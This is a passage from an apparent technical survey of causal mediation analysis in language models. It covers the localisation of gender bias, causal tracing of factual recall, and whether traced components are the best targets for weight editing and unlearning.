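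Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) later tried to solve the problem in *Dual Debiasing* by keeping the directions most strongly associated with factual gender. This preserved more of the factual gender information, but it remained hard to separate from stereotypes. In Llama 3 8B, the new edit reduced the stereotype coefficient by 47%, from 0.262 to 0.140, and the factual coefficient by 37%, from 0.333 to 0.209.

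This matters in translation because many languages require a gendered form where English does not. After a similar edit to a translation model, the gap in Czech between its scores for stereotypical and anti-stereotypical professions fell from 26.3 to 18.0 points, but the gap between its scores for men and women grew from 2.1 to 14.6. In German, the stereotype gap also fell, and the gap between men and women hardly changed.

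When mediation analysis contrasts "nurse" with "man", some top-ranked components may carry only literal gender, and removing them would do harm without reducing any stereotype. Reducing a targeted bias can also make other biases worse, according to *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025).

### Whether a mediator is the right place to intervene

Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the logit of "she" after "nurse", and a later head adds nothing to either pronoun. Silencing the first head would balance the pronouns, but so would retraining the second to add 2 to the logit of "he" whenever the prompt mentions a nurse, even though the second head had no indirect effect before retraining. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited component caused the bias. A large indirect effect also doesn't show that a component is the best one to edit, because the first head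 might also make the model write "she" after "woman", which an edit should preserve. Chintam and colleagues note that researchers had already found a similar mismatch when editing facts.

Several recent methods choose components without estimating natural indirect effects. *Attention Pruning* (2025) searches for a set of heads to remove that lowers bias while preserving ability, and reports up to 40% less gender bias. *BiasGym* (2025) switches off heads whose outputs favour a biased answer over an unbiased one. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) ranks heads by their sensitivity to fairness tests and removes only a small part of each selected head's output. It reduced the WinoBias gap in four models while raising their language-modelling loss by at most 7.2%. Mediation analysis therefore isn't necessary for finding useful targets, but to show which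 selection rule is best, the rules would have to be compared on the same model with the same intervention.

Mediation analysis identified the more effective target for reducing bias in a study of GLIP, a model that detects objects in images given a list of possible names. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao et al., 2024) measured how much more often the model wrongly detected each object in pictures of one gender than of the other. Summed over all objects in the MSCOCO dataset, the difference was 1.434, compared with about 0.3 between random halves of the images of one gender. The mediation analysis attributed more of this bias to the part of the network that processes images than to the part that processes text.

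Weng and colleagues then blurred gender in each part. In the image part, they averaged the features of the picture with those of a face of the opposite gender, which reduced bias by 22.0% on MSCOCO and 9.0% on a second dataset. In the text part, they averaged the features of the input with those of a gender-swapped version, which reduced bias by only 7.8% and 1.2%. The image intervention lowered detection precision slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2. But adding a face to a picture and swapping a word are different interventions, so the choice of component may not be the only reason the results differ. Averaging in a face of the same gender would have shown how much of the reduction came from the averaging itself.

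*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* tested the inference more directly by applying one intervention to six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers first measured each layer's indirect effect on questions such as whether a photo shows a woman with a certain occupation. They then reduced some of the MLP weights in one layer at a time to 70% of their original size and recorded the change in a bias score:

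| Layer | Size of indirect effect | Change in bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, layer 0 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Language, layer 16 | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Language, layer 31 | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| Vision, layer 0 | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Vision, layer 15 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Vision, layer 23 | 0.040 | 0.161 |

The layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely responded, while the first vision layer responded as much as the layer with the largest effect. The paper reports a correlation of 0.33, but the six pairs in the table give about −0.2. Neither figure is precise with so few layers, but the data don't support choosing targets by their indirect effects.

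The paper's formula defines the bias score as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, yet the paper counts an increase as an improvement. The larger changes might therefore only mean that the model made more mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish less bias from lost ability in the vision layers. The experiment also shrinks MLP weights, whereas the researchers measured the indirect effects by replacing a layer's whole output, and a layer could matter for one operation but not the other.

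The best target may also depend on the question. In InstructBLIP-7B, a related model, the language layers had the largest effects when the question named an occupation, but the vision layers had the largest effects when it didn't.

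## Tracing factual recall through hidden states

Besides bias, researchers have used mediation analysis mainly to study how models recall facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model may continue with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't name the city, so the model must get it from its weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that carry such an answer to the prediction.

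### Three runs on one prompt

1. The clean run processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle".
2. The corrupted run processes the same prompt, but with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher overwrites the hidden state of one token at one layer with its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

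The researcher repeats the third run for every token and layer. If a single clean state makes "Seattle" much more likely again, that state can carry much of the missing information.

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct answer o in the clean run, P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(o; clean h) for its probability when hidden state h has its clean value. Meng and colleagues define:

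TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE = P\*(o; clean h) − P\*(o)

If the corrupted run is the reference and the hidden state is the mediator Z, the clean, corrupted and restored runs give Y(x), Y(x\*) and Y(x\*, Z(x)), respectively. Pearl's total effect is then Y(x) − Y(x\*), and his natural indirect effect is Y(x\*, Z(x)) − Y(x\*).

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues sampled it ten times for each prompt, so each effect is an average over ten reference inputs, none of which corresponds to a real text. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings changed the predictions too little to be useful. Two other kinds of noise gave smaller total effects that were still large enough for tracing. Corrupting the token after the subject as well left the pattern much the same. None of these checks replaced the subject with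 another name. When Zhang and Nanda did this in the same model, the MLP peak was much lower.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

In the original study, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The largest average indirect effects were:

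| What they restored | Position | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | last token of the subject | 8.7 |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | last token of the subject | 6.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | last token of the prompt | about 8.0 |

A single hidden state in the middle of the network therefore recovered almost half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives a lower average restored probability, 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points. The appendix also lists 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it matches the reported effect, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

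Meng and colleagues call the middle layers at the last subject token the "early site" and the upper layers at the last prompt token the "late site". The late site was no surprise because it is right next to the prediction, but they present the early site as a new discovery.

Part of the early site's profile follows from the transformer architecture. In the lowest layers, restoring the clean state at the last token of "Needle" repairs only part of the name. A few layers later, that state also contains information that attention has gathered from "Space". In the upper layers, restoring it often comes too late for the information to reach the prompt's last token. We would therefore expect the effect to peak in between, whichever module recalls the fact.

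Comparing MLPs with attention is more informative, but the comparison depends on restoring ten layers at once. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention module had almost no effect, so the evidence can identify only a range of layers.

Some examples also differ from the average. The important token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the title "Madame" mattered most, which suggests that the model predicted France from the title and had learned little about the person.

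### What the direct effect would have added

Meng and colleagues did not report direct effects. A footnote explains that they found them noisy and uninformative, as Vig and colleagues had.

To measure the natural direct effect (NDE) here, a researcher would run the clean prompt with one corrupted hidden state. The other states can still carry the answer, so the direct effect will often be close to the total effect and tell us little by itself. But the gap between the two is useful:

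TE − NDE = Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x\*))

This is the total indirect effect, the probability that the intact model loses without that state's clean value. Two invented models show how far it can differ from the effect of restoring the state:

| | Model with other routes | Model without other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 27% | 27% |
| Corrupted run | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Corrupted run, one clean state | 17% | 17% |
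| Clean run, one corrupted state | 26% | 10% |
| Natural indirect effect | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| Natural direct effect | 17.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Loss from removing the state | 1 point | 17 points |
| Interaction | −7.5 points | +8.5 points |

Causal tracing gives the same result for both models, although the first depends on the state very little and the second almost entirely. Meng and colleagues describe the middle-layer MLPs as "decisive", which would fit only the second model. One more run per state would have shown which model GPT-2 XL resembles.

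### Freezing the MLPs

A hidden state passes its information through many modules, so its indirect effect doesn't show which of them matter. To isolate the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues saved the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token but held the MLP outputs at their saved values. The clean state could influence the answer only along paths that avoid those MLPs.

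This is a path-specific effect in Pearl's sense, with the corrupted run as the reference.

With the MLPs frozen, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while clean states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such shift. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to need to process early information about the subject before it can help produce the answer. After that, the later MLPs at that token matter little.

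Freezing an MLP blocks a path, but the frozen MLP also keeps adding an output based on the noisy subject, which could interfere with the clean state. A state restored at layer 2 also has many more frozen MLPs ahead of it than one restored at layer 30. The comparison with attention is important because if these side effects explained the whole result, we might expect freezing attention to produce a similar pattern. The difference between the normal and frozen effects still includes any interaction between the MLPs and the paths around them, so it doesn't measure the MLPs' contribution alone.

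Meng and colleagues hypothesised from these results that each middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model has memorised. In their account, the outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

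The tracing results fit this account but do not establish it. An MLP that only converted a name into a form that later attention heads could use would also have a large indirect effect, and freezing it would also make early states lose their influence. Meng and colleagues then tested the storage claim by editing MLP weights.

### Correct answers without recall

It can also be unclear whether the model recalled a fact at all. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) note that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it memorised her birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that many studies of recall have used. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of them, and that 365 concern facts too obscure for it to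 have memorised.

They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text that states no fact. For the shortcut prompts, they invented people, whom the model could not have memorised, and kept the answers that stayed consistent when the prompt was rephrased. For exact recall, they kept answers about well-known subjects if the answers were correct and consistent and showed no sign of a shortcut.

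In GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, causal tracing gave different results for exact recall, shortcuts, and guesses. Middle-layer MLPs were important for exact recall, as Meng and colleagues had found, but late MLPs at the last token were critical for shortcuts and guesses. An average over all correct answers therefore mixes at least two processes.

The middle-layer MLPs also mattered for ordinary text. This weakens the case that the early site is specific to facts, since these MLPs may do something more general with the subject of a sentence. However, Saynova and colleagues found differences between exact recall and ordinary text when they studied how information moves between tokens.

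### Following information from the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows where a clean state can restore an answer, but not when the last token receives the information. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the timing in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

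Their main method, attention knockout, stops one token from attending to another. Before the softmax, they set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, so the resulting weights are zero. They applied this to windows of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

When the last token could not attend to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. When it could not attend to the other words, which express the relation "is owned by", the probability fell by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. So the last token seems to receive first the relation and then the subject. Based on these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall as a three-stage process.

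**Enriching the subject.** Early MLPs add information about the subject to its last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the token's hidden state into scores for words in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final state. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP outputs ten layers at a time reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

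The last token collects information from the words that express the relation. These words need little processing first, since using their representations from very early layers did little harm to recall.

In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token extract the right property of the subject. For 68.2% of prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention module. This fell to 30.2% when the last token could not attend to the subject. The heads seem to do more than copy the answer, because it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state at the point of extraction.

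This account is consistent with Meng and colleagues' view that MLPs at the subject contribute much of the factual recall and that attention then carries information to the last token, but it gives the attention heads a larger role. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked the subject to the answer. Some of the factual information may therefore be in the heads as well as the MLPs.

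Attention knockout is a removal test, so it provides some of the evidence that causal tracing lacks. Like other methods that set values to zero, it does not measure a natural effect. It can miss information that the last token received in earlier layers, or that travelled through an intermediate word such as "owned". Reading hidden states as lists of words is approximate, especially in early layers.

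### Arithmetic and facts in the same model

If the early site reflects recall, it should matter less when the model has to calculate. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan compared recall and arithmetic in GPT-J in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023). They took questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", ran each with two sets of numbers, and inserted one module's output from the first run into the second. The indirect effect combined the proportional rise in the probability of the first question's answer with the proportional fall in the probability of the second's.

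The effects were large in the first-layer MLPs at the number tokens, and at the last token in the attention modules of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs produce the result.

They tested this by choosing pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that represents the numbers should still have an effect on these pairs, while one that represents the result should not. To summarise the change, they took the logarithm of one plus each MLP's effect and calculated what share of the sum came from the last token's MLPs in the second half of the network:

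| Task in GPT-J | Share from late MLPs at the last token |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Finding a number stated in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

The fall from 40.2% to 4.4% is strong evidence that these MLPs carry information about the result, because the task stays the same and only the contrast between the two inputs changes. The comparison with facts is harder to interpret, since the late MLPs' share can be low either because they do little or because the effects elsewhere are large. In the factual prompts, the two inputs differed only in the subject, so large effects at the subject tokens in early layers were to be expected.

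Stolfo and colleagues also compared individual neurons in layer 19, ranking its 4,096 outputs by their effect on each task. The top 400 for arithmetic with digits and with number words overlapped by 50%. The overlap between arithmetic and facts was 9% to 10%, about the same as the 9.8% expected from two random rankings. The two tasks therefore seem to rely on different parts of the layer even when both use it.

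The late site for arithmetic can also develop with training. Fine-tuning Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers brought its accuracy on them to about 40% and raised the site's share for those questions from 13.5% to 24.7%.

### Replications in newer models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing in 17 models, with 100 facts per model. In most GPT and Llama models, the largest effects at the last subject token came from early MLPs, as in the original study. In Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen, early attention at that token also had large effects. A DeepSeek model distilled into Llama behaved like Llama, so the pattern seems to depend on the base model.

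A version of the freezing experiment gave a different picture. Choe and colleagues picked the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated, held the outputs there at their corrupted values, and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
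| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the MLPs matter most in all four models. Choe and colleagues suspect that information gets around a blocked attention layer, so they also set module outputs to zero in five layers at a time. They found that early attention again mattered in Qwen, and conclude that Qwen models store many facts there.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Early attention also assembles a name from its separate tokens, and without the complete name the MLPs could not retrieve the fact, wherever it was stored. The last test measured the share of the model's top 50 words that resembled words from Wikipedia text about the subject, rather than the model's prediction of the correct answer. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 3B, so the results do not differ consistently between model families.

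Causal tracing has also been applied to mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored clean outputs at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern only the late site. They measured the gap between the logits of the true answer and a false one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the whole expert layer at layer 44 widened the gap by 0.90, and restoring the contribution of one expert out of 128 widened it by 0.46. Using the same expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the fact. But restoring the expert never made the true answer the model's top choice.

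In Mixtral 8x7B, by contrast, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than other active experts in its layer, but the two active experts together did better than other pairs. A layer's indirect effect can therefore come largely from one expert or only from a combination, and restoring the whole layer does not show which.

### Several routes to one fact

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* provides some of the evidence that the missing direct effects would have given. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B using 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

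They first looked for the earliest layer at which the model had processed the subject enough to answer, by copying the subject's hidden states from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the model still answered "German". On average, this worked from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that was enough to process the subject. In the layers they skipped, they inserted hidden states from the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject, so any information that later tokens read there would favour "English".

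These sets contained about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting embedding. They skipped at least one layer in 33% of Llama's cases and 79% of Qwen's. A single layer was usually not enough, which agrees with the earlier finding that restoring one MLP output has almost no effect.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different route that also produced the right answer for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternative routes were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. The early layers may therefore be enough for recall without being necessary. However, the model may not use the alternative routes in an ordinary run, and Hochman and colleagues leave open whether these routes are leftovers from training.

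Later tokens must often draw on the subject's states at several depths, which challenges the idea that attention simply copies a finished summary. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the completed subject state to the later layers and replaced all the subject's earlier states with those of the other person, Llama gave the wrong answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%.

### Recall from spoken questions

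In May 2026, Modica and colleagues tested whether the same mechanisms work when a model receives a question as speech instead of text. They used SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 further trained on mixed speech and text. It converts audio into discrete tokens, which the transformer processes alongside text tokens.

Modica and colleagues took their prompts from the roughly 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues had collected for GPT-2 XL. They produced spoken versions with a speech synthesiser and kept the prompts that SpiritLM answered correctly or nearly so. Their published traces cover 754 prompts. To locate the subject in each recording, they used a speech recognition model to match each word to a stretch of audio. They then corrupted the subject by adding noise to its speech tokens.

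With written prompts, SpiritLM's traces were almost identical to those of the original Llama 2, with strong effects around the subject and at the last token. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, although some remained around the subject in both the MLP and attention modules. Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanisms carry over only partially from text to speech. They report the effects as heatmaps, so the size of the drop is hard to state precisely.

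The method may account for some of that drop. A spoken word usually takes up many speech tokens, so restoring the hidden state of one speech token repairs less of the subject than restoring that of one text token. The indirect effects would then be smaller even if the model recalled the fact in the same way. Restoring all of a word's speech tokens together, and dividing the resulting indirect effect by the total effect for speech, would make speech and text easier to compare.

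The recordings are another possible cause. An automatic transcription of the spoken prompts had a word error rate of 19%, which Modica and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of proper nouns. Most subjects in this dataset are proper nouns, so SpiritLM may sometimes have had trouble identifying the subject before recalling facts about it. Modica and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the model's representations of speech and text, but say they cannot yet determine the cause.

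## Whether a mediated effect shows where knowledge is stored

Causal tracing can show that restoring a clean hidden state brings back a fact after noise has obscured the subject. Researchers often also conclude that the module that produced the state stores the fact, and that editing this module is the best way to change the fact, but each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
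|---|---|
| A hidden state mediates recall | Restoring or removing the state changes the probability of the answer |
| The module that writes the state stores the fact | The answer comes from that module's weights, not from information that earlier layers passed to it |
| Editing that module is the best way to change the fact | Edits there work better than equally strong edits elsewhere, for the same fact |

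Causal tracing provides evidence that a component mediates an effect, but not that it stores the knowledge involved. A hidden state can carry an answer that an earlier layer produced, and even an MLP with a large effect of its own may only convert the information it receives into another form.

### A rank-one edit as a test of storage

Meng and colleagues tested the storage claim by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k\* is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token, averaged over several texts that end with the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME searches for a value v\*, an MLP output that would produce the answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. It then updates the matrix:

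Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, so subjects whose keys make this product close to zero keep their old values.

Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After editing, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on nearly all of the original prompts and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer worked equally well on the original prompts but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with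 "a fellow physician", but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

These results show that one MLP matrix can hold a new association that the rest of the model can use across different wordings. They don't show that the old association was in the same matrix, because ROME only searches for an output that produces the new answer. A strong enough output could override the old answer wherever it comes from.

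Meng and colleagues got better evidence by trying the edit at different layers and tokens. The edit generalised best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the early site that tracing had found. But the editing and tracing results are both averages over many facts, so they could match even if, for each fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect were no better to edit than its neighbours.

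### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for individual facts. They used GPT-J and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at a time and took the largest effect at any token. They expressed it as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed:

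tracing effect = [P\*(o; clean MLP outputs) − P\*(o)] / [P(o) − P\*(o)]

In their Space Needle example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Restoring it to 0.462 would give a tracing effect of 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured how much of the possible increase in its probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = [P_after(new) − P_before(new)] / [1 − P_before(new)]

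If facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit in GPT-J. Some appeared in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, rewrite scores averaged 99% and had a correlation of −0.13 with the tracing effect. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

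Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score across layers:

| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The tracing effect therefore adds almost nothing to predictions of edit success once we know which layer the researchers edited. This is partly because ROME works so well. It averaged over 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from poor edits at the last layer, and tracing had little left to explain. The finding still held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes, and scores based on rephrased prompts or similar subjects.

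### Making the edit resemble the trace

Inserting a false fact differs from tracing in several ways, so Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject |
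| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise obscures the subject |

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT (which spreads a similar edit over several layers), and with fine-tuning of one or five layers. These broader tests largely answer the worry about ROME's near-perfect scores. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

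The relation was strongest for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the same target answer, but without noise, and it showed a weaker relation. Tracing and Fact Forcing both involve intervening at some point in the model to help it recover from a damaged subject, so some agreement is unsurprising. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose a layer for each fact.

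### How an edit can work away from the traced layer

The argument from mediation to editing fails because tracing results don't correlate with editing success, but we can't tell from this which step is wrong. Tracing may not find where a fact is stored, or the best place to edit a fact may not be where it is stored.

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures which states carry information during a run, while an edit changes weights. They still think tracing is informative about factual recall, and note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, which tracing had singled out.

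An edit can also overwrite a fact without finding where it is stored. To insert "Paris", it only has to make "Paris" the model's most likely answer. Fact Erasure does not require finding the fact either, because the model only has to stop giving the answer, and an edit can achieve this by suppressing "Seattle" at the output while leaving the stored association intact. The Fact Erasure results therefore need not count against this explanation, even though we might expect a method that locates a fact to help with erasing it.

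Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what several others contribute. Suppose the middle layers add 5 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit to a later layer adds 12 to the logit of "Paris". The model then outputs "Paris", although the middle layers' weights haven't changed. On this view, many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. The alternative recall routes that Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen make this more plausible.

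Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another possibility, that an edit activates a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an MLP has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no influence on later layers. The second could change the answer but is zero on both prompts. The state is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. Patching the Eiffel Tower's value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 into the Colosseum's state turns that state into (0, 1). The patch has used the difference in the first coordinate to set the second, so the answer may change to "Paris".

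Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along a single direction has approximately the same effect as a corresponding rank-one edit. ROME could therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This is a possible explanation for the GPT-J results, but it doesn't establish how many of the 652 edits worked this way.

Like an edit that reduces bias, a successful edit to a fact is weak evidence about location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads improved the model's answers more than adding one at random heads, which would normally count as good evidence that the selected heads matter.

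Wang and Veitch then optimised the edit separately for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough alone. The selected heads probably looked special because the simpler edit relied on the same activation statistics used to choose them. Comparisons between locations are therefore fair only if the edit at each one is close to the best possible.

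### Choosing layers in newer models

Some editing methods still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total indirect effect. In Qwen3, instruction tuning moved the peak effect from layer 8 to layer 14, so layers chosen for the base model might not suit the tuned one.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared three ways of choosing a layer for an improved version of ROME. They searched for the best layer for each fact, used the single layer that worked best across the whole dataset, or chose the layer by causal mediation analysis. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, the rewrite accuracy was:

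| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Best fixed layer | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mediation analysis | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The fixed layer had an advantage here because Datta and colleagues chose it by its editing results on the same test set. But they found that layers chosen on other data also generalised well. On the other datasets, a fixed layer usually came even closer to the best layer for each fact. As with GPT-J, the choice of which layer to edit matters, but tracing is not the best way to choose it.

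Other results are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger indirect effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers with small tracing effects.

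These findings can be consistent with those of Hase and colleagues. A correlation across layers shows that tracing finds a good region on average, as Meng and colleagues also found, but not that it can find the right layer for a particular fact. The results for Dream show that even this average agreement depends on the model.

### Removing a fact for good

Unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model, is a more demanding test than editing. If an edit only overrides a fact, the fact may reappear when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for examining the model's parameters as well as its behaviour.

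Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, claim that localisation does help if it finds the right mechanism. They compared causal tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the output, with a search for the MLPs that look up facts. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they looked for the layers where a probe became sharply more accurate at reading the sport. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer to the output, and then the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components. This second method measures a kind of path-specific effect, so it is also a form of mediation analysis.

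Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to replace each athlete's sport with a wrong one. To check whether the original facts were gone, they retrained the models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy when they had chosen components by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup MLPs. After the edits guided by tracing, probes could still decode the original sport from early layers almost perfectly.

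Guo and colleagues conclude that tracing tends to select components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, rather than the components the fact comes from. If they are right, a component's mediated effect does not establish that it stores the fact. The relearning evidence comes from only one of their tasks, because in the others the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited.

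In two other studies, researchers chose in advance where the model would store a fact, so they didn't have to find it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, selected a random 10% of the value vectors in a model's MLPs. Each value vector is the row of an MLP's second matrix that one inner neuron adds to the output. They taught the model facts about fictitious authors while updating only the selected vectors, then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

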